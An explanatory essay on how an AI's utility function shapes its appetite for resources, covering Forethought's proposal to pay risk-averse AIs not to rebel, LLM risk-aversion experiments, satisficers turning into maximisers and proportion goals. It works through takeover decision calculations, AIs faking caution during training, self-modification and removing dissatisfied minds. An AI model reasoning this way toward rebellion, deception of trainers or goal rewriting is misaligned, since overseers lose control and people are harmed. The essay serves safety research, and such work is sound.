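Ordinary computer arithmetic stores about 16 significant digits. A program that calculates 1 − e^(−R) in this format gets exactly 1 once R reaches 38. The asymptotic goal therefore becomes a capped one in that program, which gives 38 galaxies the same value as 20 billion.

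A better program would avoid this. Subtracting 1 from every utility changes none of the AI's choices, so the program can use −e^(−R) instead, and the same format can then represent the difference made by each extra galaxy up to about the 745th. If no gamble is involved, the AI doesn't need the exponential at all. It can choose between 99 galaxies for certain and 100 for certain by comparing the two numbers.

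The limited precision of the AI's probabilities is harder to avoid. Besides winning a galaxy, launching a probe might slightly raise the chance of an accident at home or slightly lower the chance that a rival gets to the galaxy first. An AI with 99 galaxies and utility 1 − e^(−R) would have to know that these side effects cancel out to more than forty decimal places before the value of the hundredth galaxy could determine its choice. No estimate of a real risk is nearly that precise. The AI may still launch the probe, but its choice will depend on the side effects, much as a capped AI's would.

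With this goal, the gain from another galaxy becomes too small to justify everyday risks long before the hundredth. Even the fifteenth isn't worth a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything.

The AI would not necessarily be lazy. Forethought points out that utility differences describe an agent's preferences between gambles, not how hard it will work. People often work less for an extra dollar once they are rich because they also dislike effort. An AI that does not dislike effort could work as steadily for the hundredth galaxy as for the first.

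### Training AIs to have a low ceiling

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's proposal for paying AIs not to rebel, want the ceiling to be so low that an ordinary salary nearly reaches it. They recommend *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α (alpha) sets how fast utility levels off. This is the same curve as before with dollars in place of galaxies. Their main example uses α = 0.01, which gives $100 a utility of 0.63 and $1,000 a utility of 0.99995. Everything else in the universe could add only 0.00005 to that.

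An AI with this function would value a guaranteed $69 as much as a gamble with a 50% chance of getting the whole universe and a 50% chance of getting nothing. To give up a similar gamble, the linear AI in the last section would need half the universe, and the logarithmic AI would need a fifth of a galaxy.

In practice an AI can't be certain that people will pay. Suppose it gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success, and gives people only a 51% chance of keeping their promise if it cooperates. Either way, failure leaves it with nothing. Winning the universe has a utility of practically 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. An offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), and the AI cooperates if

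0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, or x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2. Forethought rounds this up to $394. Spread out as a wage, with future pay discounted at 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day.

The required offer is inversely proportional to α. With α = 0.000001, which is 10,000 times smaller, it is about $3.94 million, or a wage of roughly $1,000 a day. That AI would still give up its chance at the universe for that amount, but it hardly looks risk-averse when the sums are small. It is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so nobody could discover its low upper limit by offering it gambles of that size.

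We can keep shrinking α until utility levels off only at cosmic scales. With R measured in galaxies, an AI with the goal 1 − e^(−R) would want just under four galaxies instead of $394. If utility levelled off on the scale of the entire reachable universe, with α equal to one per 20 billion galaxies, the AI would want 97% of the universe before it cooperated. A linear AI with the same doubts about payment would want 98%.

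The value of α can also be too high. Suppose an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if α = 0.01 but steals if α = 0.1, because $10 already gives it most of the utility it could have.

To produce AIs like this, Forethought suggests offering them real gambles during training, reinforcing the choice with the higher expected utility under the CARA function, and letting them spend their winnings. With α = 0.01, the AI should choose an even chance of $10 or nothing over a certain $4. When every amount is ten times larger, it should choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

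An AI that treats dollars this way might still want galaxies for some other purpose. Forethought answers that money and computing power can be turned into almost anything. An AI that values paperclips linearly, knows that each dollar buys the same number of clips, and picks the action that best serves its goal will be risk-neutral about dollars. Training it to be risk-averse about dollars must therefore change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought conjectures that the goal would change, because false beliefs and bad reasoning would hurt the AI's performance elsewhere in training. This argument is also the reason for paying in real resources, since an AI could learn to be risk-averse about a made-up score and still want unlimited paperclips.

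### Would an AI keep such a goal?

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks absurd. Forethought agrees that the preference seems unwise but sees nothing that would push even a clever AI to drop it.

First, a CARA agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies the four axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. It can compare any two options, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It also satisfies continuity, the axiom that caused problems for unbounded goals. Under the last axiom, independence, mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportions, never reverses the agent's preference between them. An agent that violates the axioms can be exploited by a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look good to it but leave it with less than it had at the start. The usual money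 pumps don't work on a CARA agent. If its probabilities are also consistent, nobody can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose.

A subtler threat is that a risk-averse AI might start acting as if it were risk-neutral because it expects to face many favorable bets. Many risk-averse agents would refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would accept a long series of them. Over a hundred such bets, the average gain is $5,000 and the chance of a net loss is about one in 2,300.

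A CARA agent never makes this switch. When bets are independent, the exponential of their sum is the product of their separate exponentials. With α = 0.01, the average of e^(−0.01x) for one bet is

½e^1 + ½e^(−2) ≈ 1.43.

A figure above 1 means the bet makes the AI worse off. For a hundred bets the figure is 1.43^100, so the series is much worse than a single bet. The AI would pay about $35.50 to avoid one bet and $3,550 to avoid all hundred.

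The same arithmetic applies to an AI that runs as many copies. CARA copies have no reason to agree to all gamble, whereas copies with other kinds of risk aversion could agree to it because each prefers the world in which they all gamble.

These arguments show that CARA is consistent, but a linear goal satisfies the same four axioms, at least over the finite stakes of the reachable universe. Reflecting on the axioms therefore gives an AI no reason to switch from either one to the other. An agent that pays thousands of dollars to avoid a series of bets with a 99.96% chance of not losing is coherent, but its other values or habits of thought may conflict with that preference. Forethought accepts that real AIs will only approximate CARA and that the approximations might be exploitable, but replies that limited computing power causes those weaknesses, so changing the AI's preferences would not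 fix them.

A small departure from the formula could make an AI want galaxies without making its preferences inconsistent. Suppose training leaves the AI with the CARA function at α = 0.01 plus a linear term worth 10⁻³⁰ per dollar. The combined function also satisfies all four axioms. For a prize of $10 million, the linear term adds only 10⁻²³, which no test could detect. If the AI values the universe at $10⁴⁰, the same term adds ten billion, and the bounded part of the goal becomes irrelevant.

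### When no payment is enough

Even a perfect CARA agent will cooperate only if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If p is the chance of payment and q the chance of success, the smallest offer that works is

x = (1/α) × ln(p / (p − q)).

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Offer needed, α = 0.01 | Offer needed, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 | $0.81 million |
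| 50% | 51% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 90% | 95% | $294 | $2.94 million |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 | $4.71 million |
| 99% | 98% | None is enough | None is enough |

People can afford to pay an AI with such a goal to cooperate until its chance of taking over is almost as high as the chance that they will keep their promise. If takeover is more likely to succeed than the promise is to be kept, no payment is enough. A very powerful AI might be nearly certain that it could take over, while promises from people and companies always carry some chance of failure. It would then rebel for a tiny increase in its chance of getting what it wants, and would gain control of the universe as a by-product.

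Forethought accepts this. It hopes the plan will work on earlier, weaker AIs, including versions of the same AI partway through training. These AIs would have to consider that an apparent chance to take over might be a test, or that someone might be monitoring them. Developers could pay them to reveal any hostile goals and to help make later systems safe. The plan therefore gives people more time, and its value depends on how they use it.

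CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower limit. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. With α = 0.01, a score of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while utility can never exceed 1, however many blue paperclips there are. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI this averse to bad outcomes might seem likely to seize control to prevent them.

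Forethought tests this by adding a 20% risk of 2,000 red paperclips to the earlier choice and supposing that a successful takeover would remove it. Rebelling then leaves a 10% chance of the disaster. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but in 51% of those cases people pay the AI, and it makes 394 blue paperclips. At such a low point on the AI's utility curve, that small improvement recovers about 98% of the lost utility. The chance of a disaster without payment is 9.8%, just under the 10% from rebelling, and the AI still cooperates. This result again requires payment to be more likely than a successful takeover, and it requires the payment to be of some use after the disaster.

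### Risk aversion in language models

Developers can't train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. Forethought is cautiously optimistic because the CARA formula is simple and trainers can easily check whether a choice obeys it. It cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o make risk-averse choices. However, an AI that already had an ambitious goal could fake caution during training, and even an AI that wasn't faking might be cautious only about sums like those it saw in training.

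In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far risk aversion learned from small gambles generalizes to larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each choice was between a safe option, "Cooperate", with a better chance of a modest reward, and a risky option with a worse chance of an enormous reward.

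The untrained model chose Cooperate about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, whether or not the examples included questions with tied answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. They conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. Failing to cooperate about 30% of the time is much too often if an AI gets many chances to rebel.

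The questions were also somewhat artificial. The prompts included an instruction to treat huge dollar figures as correspondingly huge amounts of resources, since no economy contains such sums. The results show how the model answers questions about large numbers, and a model could learn to answer these cautiously without having any settled view about the resources.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models risk aversion without training them on menus of options with numerical odds. They wrote twelve short constitutions, each describing an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) at α = 0.01. Such an agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. One copy of the model answered with the constitution in its instructions, and a second copy learned to answer the same way without seeing the constitution. The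 training used 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to charity grants.

The tests then used such menus. In one, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing the whole $70,000. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. A risk-neutral agent picks the second, but the CARA agent picks the first because, at these sums, its choice depends almost entirely on which gamble has the smaller chance of ruin.

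The method worked far better on some models than on others. All four models followed a constitution easily while it was in their instructions. After training, Google's two Gemma models (12 and 31 billion parameters) nearly matched their teachers, while the two Qwen models (9 and 27 billion) improved much less. The ranking changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the form of the questions, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task. The best Qwen students then made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. The 90% and 95% figures are for the best of twelve students, so a typical student would do worse. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

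Some student models learned the wrong amount of caution. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to be near the point of indifference. Training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate reward. Although the models became more averse to gambles, their expressed interest in gaining wealth, measured by a separate questionnaire, changed little.

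Models can also have some curvature before anyone tries to add it. In November, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered six models a hypothetical gamble in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. The gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its average value. The researchers varied the sure amount offered as an alternative to find the point at which each model switched, and raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million. The table gives the discount, meaning how far below that average each model valued the gamble.

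| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | within 4% of 0 |

Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. The models may be copying people, who tend to do the same, or their safety training may have taught them to take more care when more is at risk. The benchmark also doesn't separate a dislike of risk from having little use for more money. Across all its tests, newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral than older ones, apparently because they more often just calculate the average payout.

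None of the six behaves like the CARA agent with α = 0.01, which would discount this gamble by 1% at $10, by 43% at $1,000 and by almost 50% at $10 million. A logarithmic agent with no other wealth would discount it by 13% at every level, close to Opus's and Gemini's discounts at the top of the range. An agent with γ = 2, the bounded function in the last section's table, would discount it by 25%, close to Sonnet's figure. If each model's curve kept its shape from $10 million to a galaxy, Sonnet's goal would have a ceiling and Opus's would not. But the frontier models' discounts were still changing within the range of the test.

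A flat result is also hard to interpret. An agent with α = 10⁻¹² would look risk-neutral at $10 million, yet it would give up a 50% chance of the universe for a 51% chance of about $4 trillion. For Qwen3-8B, there is some evidence at higher stakes, since the untrained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also almost always took the risky option when the stakes were astronomical.

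## Why an AI with a finite goal might still want more

An AI that wants ten galaxies full of paperclips has no use for an eleventh if it is sure that the ten are full and will stay full, but it might never be that sure. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a modest goal could still want everything within reach. It might doubt that it has achieved the goal, want to defend what it has achieved, or have a second goal with no limit. These arguments rest on different premises and differ greatly in how much they imply the AI would value another galaxy.

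### Checking 32 paperclips

Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specifications. It could then run more tests in case the first ones went wrong. Each round of tests would be worth far less than the one before, but the AI would keep testing, and gathering resources for tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

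The wording of the goal affects how the AI uses resources. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reports that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed an AI that has to make a million paperclips. That AI could keep making spares in case some of the million don't count. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips would fail if it made a 33rd, so it can use more resources only to check the result.

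To see what the checking is worth, give success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. The AI's expected utility is then simply its probability of success, and a galaxy is worth however much it raises that probability. Bostrom's argument needs four premises:

1. The AI prefers a higher probability of success to a lower one, however small the difference.
2. It is never completely certain of success.
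3. More resources would reduce the doubt that remains.
4. The reduction is worth more than whatever the AI gives up or risks to get the resources.

Any AI that maximises expected utility satisfies the first premise. The second is hard to deny for a goal about physical objects, since the AI's only evidence comes from its sensors and memory. The third premise is much less certain.

Suppose the AI assigns utility 1 to success and 0 to failure, and its probability of success is already 1 − 10⁻⁹. Using the whole reachable universe can add at most 10⁻⁹ to its expected utility, or an average of 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for each of 20 billion galaxies.

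Most of the gain would come from the earliest checks, which need few resources. Say there is a 1% chance that the AI has miscounted, and each independent recount misses a mistake one time in a thousand. After ten recounts, which the AI could do with a camera and a desk, the chance of an undiscovered mistake is 10⁻³².

Recounting leaves only the doubts that apply to every count. Every camera might have the same fault, or the AI might have misunderstood what counts as a paperclip. A computer the size of a galaxy could perhaps help with the second problem by letting the AI think about it for longer, but it might not help at all with some others. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence may consider it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation. If an AI gives this a probability of 1%, thinks that simulated paperclips don't count, and has no way to find out whether it is in a simulation,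 its probability of success can never rise above 99%. It has ten million times as much doubt as the AI that was sure to within a billionth, but this doubt gives it no reason to want a galaxy.

A check is also useless if the AI can't act on the result. Bostrom points out in a footnote that information has no value to an agent if the agent knows it will never affect a decision. If d is the AI's remaining doubt, and s is the share of it that another galaxy would allow the AI to find and repair, then

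value of the galaxy = d × s.

With d = 10⁻⁹ and s = 0.001, the galaxy is worth 10⁻¹². If s is zero, the galaxy is worth nothing, however large d is. A deadline can make s zero. Suppose the goal is to have 32 paperclips on a certain table at noon. After noon the AI may still be unsure whether it succeeded, but short of time travel it can't change the outcome, and no probe could reach another galaxy before noon.

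Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives a general condition for unlimited demand. Its example is an AI that gets a utility of 1 if it has painted at least one car pink, and so prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. If the AI can always improve its chance slightly by using one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, it will use up all the energy in the universe. This is true, but the condition is hard to meet. However little doubt remains, there must be an option that reduces it further, and that option must still be better after the AI has counted every risk that comes with it.

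The AI could escape its doubts by replacing its goal with one it has obviously achieved. An AI that judges the change by its present goal wouldn't do this, because a future self with a different goal would stop looking after the paperclips. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes this argument formally, but warns that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build agents that value the future in a faulty way. Such an agent could switch to a trivial goal and then strive only to survive, and it might still want resources to protect itself.

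### Keeping a car red

Yudkowsky and Soares's own example is an AI that cares only about painting a particular car red. It could always spend more energy on making sure the car is red, much as the paperclip AI recounts its clips. It could also build defences around the car to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

The second kind of demand arises only if the goal is for the car to *stay* red. An AI that only wants to have painted it once has nothing to defend. If the car must stay red for a very long time, defence can be worth far more than checking, because small risks add up. Suppose the chance of losing the red paint is one in a billion each year. The AI's probability of success is 1 − 10⁻⁹ over one year, the same as before, but only e⁻¹, or 37%, over a billion years. If extra resources made the yearly risk ten times smaller, the probability over a billion years would rise to 90%. Those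 resources are worth about 0.54 to the AI, more than half of the most it could achieve.

The AI could probably handle vandals, rust and asteroids from within the solar system, so these threats don't mean it needs other galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might see people as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence, but removing that threat only requires control of the Earth. In their account, the AI would want other galaxies in case distant aliens turn up millions of years from now.

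In a simple model, there is a 1% chance that an alien civilisation with a billion galaxies will one day attack, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources. With one galaxy, the AI would almost certainly lose. With all 20 billion galaxies in reach, it would win about 95% of the time, which raises its overall chance of keeping the car red by nearly 0.01. The second galaxy adds about 10⁻¹¹ to that chance, and the hundred-millionth adds almost as much. So an AI that wants only one red car could value galaxies almost as a linear AI does, at least for the first hundred million.

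Nobody knows whether the 1% is close to correct, and the rule for who wins is a guess. If defenders have a large advantage, a few galaxies might be enough. If no aliens exist, the AI doesn't need the extra galaxies for defence. More resources wouldn't help against some threats, such as a law of physics that makes all matter decay eventually. Expansion can also create dangers. Bostrom observes that a ruling AI unsure it will remain stable might avoid developing technologies that could threaten it from within, and self-copying colonies billions of light years away could be one of them. The same questions apply to an AI that cares about a whole planet instead of a car.

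### One part without a limit

Most goals are less clearly limited than wanting a red car. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't hoard oxygen canisters. The same people might keep improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it. Someone with both a limited desire and an open-ended one always has a use for more resources.

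We can build an AI like this by adding a small linear part to the asymptotic goal from the last section:

u(R) = 0.999(1 − e^(−R)) + 0.001 × R / (2 × 10¹⁰),

where R is the number of galaxies. If the AI had every galaxy within reach, the bounded part would supply 99.9% of its utility and the linear part 0.1%.

The bounded part levels off so quickly that, from the 32nd galaxy on, the linear part adds more per galaxy than the bounded part does. By the fortieth, the bounded part adds almost nothing, and each further galaxy, up to the last, adds about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

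Like the paperclip maker, this AI takes every free galaxy, but it is much less willing to gamble. It would risk losing everything to get one more galaxy only if the chance of loss were no more than one in 20 trillion. The table shows what happens if an AI with a hundred galaxies can stake them all for a chance to win the rest.

| Goal | Takes a free galaxy? | Largest acceptable risk of losing everything |
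|---|---|---|
| Bounded part only | Yes | 4 × 10⁻⁴² % |
| Mixed, linear part worth 0.1% of the total | Yes | 0.1% |
| Mixed, linear part worth 10% of the total | Yes | 10% |
| Linear part only | Yes | 99.9999995% |

With a hundred galaxies, the AI in the second row already has a utility of about 0.999. If it gambled them for the whole universe, winning would raise its utility to 1 and losing would drop it to 0, so it refuses the gamble if the chance of losing is above 0.1%. It would also give up a 50% chance of the whole universe for a guaranteed seven-tenths of a galaxy.

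The 0.1% describes the value of the whole universe, and people who saw the AI only on Earth could easily get it wrong. When this AI has almost nothing, the bounded part makes extra resources 20 trillion times as valuable as the linear part does. Now suppose the ratio at the start were only a thousand to one, which gives

u(R) = 0.999(1 − e^(−R)) + 0.001 × R.

On Earth, this AI would also look 99.9% satisfiable. But over the whole universe, the linear part of its goal is worth 20 million, while the bounded part is worth 1. If it had a hundred galaxies, it would gamble them all for any chance above about one in 18 million of winning the whole universe.

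Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) considers a similar mixture. It proposes that developers give an AI the easily provided things it wants, such as a high score on each task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. This could fail if 90% of the AI's preferences are easy to satisfy and 10% are ambitious in a harmful way. Once the easy part is satisfied, Redwood Research expects the AI to behave much like an entirely ambitious one, except that it would be far more afraid of getting caught, because it would lose the reward. Similarly, in the third row of the table, the linear part decides every choice that puts nothing at risk, while the bounded part still counts heavily in a gamble.

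The unlimited part of an AI's goals need not be hostile. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* also describes an AI that is 90% reward-seeking and 10% helpful, harmless and honest. Giving it the reward might make it act as if it were wholly helpful.

Yudkowsky thinks a complicated goal is likely to contain an unlimited part, because a goal about the whole world is simpler than one with an added limit on space, time and effort. If a goal has a hundred pieces, he argues, probably at least one of them could always do a little better with one more erg of energy. This can hold even if unlimited pieces are rare. If each of the hundred pieces has an independent 3% chance of being unlimited, there is a 95% chance that at least one is.

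But the same arithmetic applies to pieces that count against expansion. If each piece has a 3% chance of being a dislike of disturbing distant galaxies, there is also a 95% chance that the goal contains at least one such dislike. An AI with both an insatiable desire and this dislike would settle another galaxy only if the desire outweighed the dislike. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that adding a satisfiable desire to an insatiable one leaves the total insatiable, but this doesn't hold for every mixture, because expansion frustrates some desires.

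### Is a finite goal safer?

An AI with a finite goal would refuse many gambles that a linear AI would accept. Suppose an AI needs its car to stay red for one year and sees only a one-in-a-billion chance that it won't. The AI could attempt a world takeover with a 99.9% chance of success, but if it failed, people would repaint the car. Success could add at most 10⁻⁹ to its expected utility, while the risk of failure would subtract about 10⁻³, a million times as much. The paperclip maker might attempt a takeover with only a 1% chance of success, because it could gain the resources of the whole universe.

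The red-car AI is cautious because it has something to lose. An AI may have much less to lose if its goal is to make 32 paperclips and they count for ever once made. If it rebels and people switch it off, it has still very probably succeeded, and it loses only the chance to check. If quiet checking would reduce the probability that it has miscounted or otherwise failed from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², a takeover has to do better than that to be worthwhile. A successful takeover would reduce this probability to zero, and a failed one would leave it at 10⁻⁹. A takeover with a 99% chance of working therefore leaves an average probability of 10⁻¹¹, which is worse than quiet checking, so the AI doesn't rebel. With a 99.99% chance, the average falls to 10⁻¹³, and the AI rebels even though this raises its chance of success by less than one in a trillion.

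The protection also disappears when an AI can expand without risk. Bostrom's claim about the 32 paperclips applies if the extra resources have "no relevant cost" to the AI, which might be true once it has defeated its rivals.

Making such an AI more intelligent may not bring it closer to this point. A more intelligent AI can find safer ways to take over, but it can also become more certain that it has already achieved its goal, which leaves it less to gain. The theory doesn't determine whether the tiny risk of a takeover or the tiny gain from it shrinks faster. A finite goal is most reassuring in an AI that is strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to be confident of the result.

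Even an AI that really is satisfied with a small share of the universe could be deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI that needs only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and its easiest way to reach the others might be to use up Earth's resources first.

### Accepting what is good enough

So far the AI has always chosen the best option it could find. A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough. If Arbital's car painter is allowed to stop at a 95% chance of success, it doesn't need to increase that chance by another billionth.

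A capped AI maximises the expected value of a utility that stops rising at some point, say at nine paperclips. A satisficer of the kind discussed here has a utility that keeps rising with every clip, but it is satisfied once the *expected* number reaches nine. It would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The capped AI would turn that gamble down and make nine clips.

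Stuart Armstrong, the co-author of the study on launching probes, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficing would not last. His satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If it can rewrite itself, it has another way to reach the target, which is to become an AI that maximises paperclips. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

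E[U, if a maximiser is at work] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer is at work].

If a satisficer would reach the target, a maximiser would too, unless others punish the AI for being a maximiser. Armstrong argued that when the task is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself as a maximiser, rewriting is the easier option. He concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

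A reader supplied a case in which the satisficer *has* to change. Sally, a satisficer, is on a game show and wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, which gives her an expected ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. To reach her target, she therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the coin toss.

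Sally could solve her problem less drastically by choosing a whole plan in advance instead of one move at a time. She could then plan to refuse the nine clips and stay a satisficer. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer who plans ahead will behave like a maximiser anyway. That is true in Sally's case, because only one plan reaches the target. Another reader replied that when several plans reach the target, the satisficer can still choose among them by its original rule.

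### From "may" to "will"

Outside such special cases, Armstrong's inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer. Remaining a satisficer is usually acceptable too. Arbital likewise says that a satisficer is content to build another satisficer but may also be content to build a maximiser. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* with the example of a very lazy person, who seems harmless until they get the chance to create a tireless servant to do all their work.

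Whether the satisficer takes the maximising option depends on how it chooses among acceptable ones. If it picks whichever takes the least effort, the choice depends on the task. Painting a car is easier than designing a new AI to paint it, but curing cancer may well be harder than building an AI that will work on the problem without rest. However, the easiest way for an AI to get help is to copy itself, and the copies would also be satisficers. A different AI might not share its goal, so the satisficer would have to solve an alignment problem of its own. Armstrong's satisficer could become a maximiser more easily than most, just by deleting its rule for when to stop.

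If the satisficer picks among acceptable options at random, the chance that it has created a maximiser grows with each choice. Say one choice in 10,000 leads it to create one. After 50,000 choices, the chance that it has done so at least once is 99.3%. The change is also hard to reverse, because a maximiser has good reason to protect its goal, while the satisficer had no particular reason to remain one. A long-lived AI will therefore almost certainly make the change if it has some fixed chance of doing so each time, but not if it has a rule that always steers it towards another option.

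According to Arbital, such a rule would probably be hard to apply everywhere, because an AI's thinking involves many small steps, and at each one taking the highest-ranking answer may be as easy as taking any good one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is deeper. They expect "push on reality in this direction" to be a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than "push a little, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They base this prediction on the failure of attempts so far and don't offer a proof.

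The demand for galaxies also depends on the utility function the maximiser inherits. Armstrong's satisficer has a target of nine paperclips, but its underlying goal is linear, so without the target it wants every galaxy within reach. Arbital's car painter has a utility that can't exceed 1. If it was content at 0.95 and becomes a maximiser, it can gain at most 0.05 more, and it will want galaxies only as far as they help it check or repair the paint.

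Several designs try to make creating a maximiser unattractive to the AI. One of Armstrong's readers proposed an AI that gets a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximiser would overshoot the range, so this AI would strongly prefer not to create one. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* develops related algorithms that aim to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. Such designs can still fail badly if the details of the rule are wrong. Armstrong considered a satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the target, and saw that it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, to avoid receiving evidence that would lower its expected utility.

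The *quantilizer*, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of the things it might ordinarily do. This makes any particular action at most a hundred times likelier than it would ordinarily be. If its ordinary behaviour would create a maximiser one time in a trillion, the quantilizer does so at most one time in ten billion, and over 50,000 choices the risk is at most about five in a million. According to Arbital, the design's advantage is that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, isn't indifferent to becoming a maximiser. Arbital also notes that a quantilizer will tend to fall short of a good long-term future if ordinary behaviour is very unlikely to produce one. One of the researchers behind Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs says nobody has yet settled how to train a quantilizer.

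## Goals about proportions rather than counts

An AI has a *count goal* if it wants as many satisfied minds as possible, and a *proportion goal* if it wants the largest possible share of minds to be satisfied. The two goals often lead to the same action. Wolff, a philosopher at University College London, points out that whatever maximises total happiness also maximises average happiness, unless the population size changes. Settling a galaxy usually changes the population size, so the two goals can then lead to different actions.

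If an AI's goal is to maximize a proportion, the value it places on a galaxy depends on the denominator. The denominator could be a fixed total, a population the AI can enlarge or shrink, or the combined holdings of the AI and its rivals.

### A share of everything within reach

Suppose an AI wants to turn the largest possible fraction of the 20 billion reachable galaxies into gardens. If it has converted g galaxies, its utility is

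U(g) = g / (2 × 10¹⁰).

Each galaxy adds 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to the fraction, whether it is the first or the last, and after the last there is nothing left to gain. Because the fraction is a count divided by a constant, this AI has as much reason to acquire each galaxy as the paperclip maker does, accepts the same gambles, and can't meet its goal with less than the whole reachable universe.

The two AIs differ if there might be far more galaxies than we think. A one in a trillion chance of vastly more resources could sway the paperclip maker, but it is worth at most a trillionth to the gardener, because a fraction can't exceed 1 however large the total is. The gardener therefore values resources linearly without facing the St Petersburg problem.

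The goal must also specify when a galaxy has to be "within reach" to count. Ord calculates that the expansion of space will eventually leave only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group reachable from Earth. Converting just those 55 would give the AI about three billionths of the galaxies reachable today. But if its share is measured against the galaxies reachable from Earth at the time, the AI can convert the 55 and wait for the rest to move out of reach, which brings its share to 100%.

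### Converting, diluting and removing

In a world of 8 billion minds where 90% are satisfied, 800 million are not. An AI that wants to raise the satisfied share can satisfy the dissatisfied minds, remove them, or add new satisfied minds.

| Method | To reach 99% | To reach 99.9% | To reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting | Satisfy 720 million | Satisfy 792 million | Satisfy 800 million |
| Diluting | Add 72 billion | Add 792 billion | No number is enough |
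| Removing | Remove 727 million | Remove 793 million | Remove 800 million |

Dilution needs more space than the other options, but still not much. If one star can support ten billion minds, 72 billion newcomers would need about seven stars.

The returns from dilution also fall quickly. With D dissatisfied minds in a population of N, the satisfied share is 1 − D/N, and one more satisfied mind raises it by about

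D / N².

Because N is squared, a population ten times larger makes each newcomer worth a hundredth as much. Once the AI has filled a galaxy of 5 × 10¹¹ stars with satisfied minds, the share is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ short of perfect, and filling all the other galaxies can't add more than that. If D is zero, a newcomer adds nothing. An AI that instead wanted to increase the number of satisfied minds would value the last galaxy as much as the first.

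Expansion can even work against such a goal. If everyone on Earth is satisfied, a colony that might produce one dissatisfied mind lowers the expected share of satisfied minds. An AI with this goal would rather keep a small population that it can watch closely.

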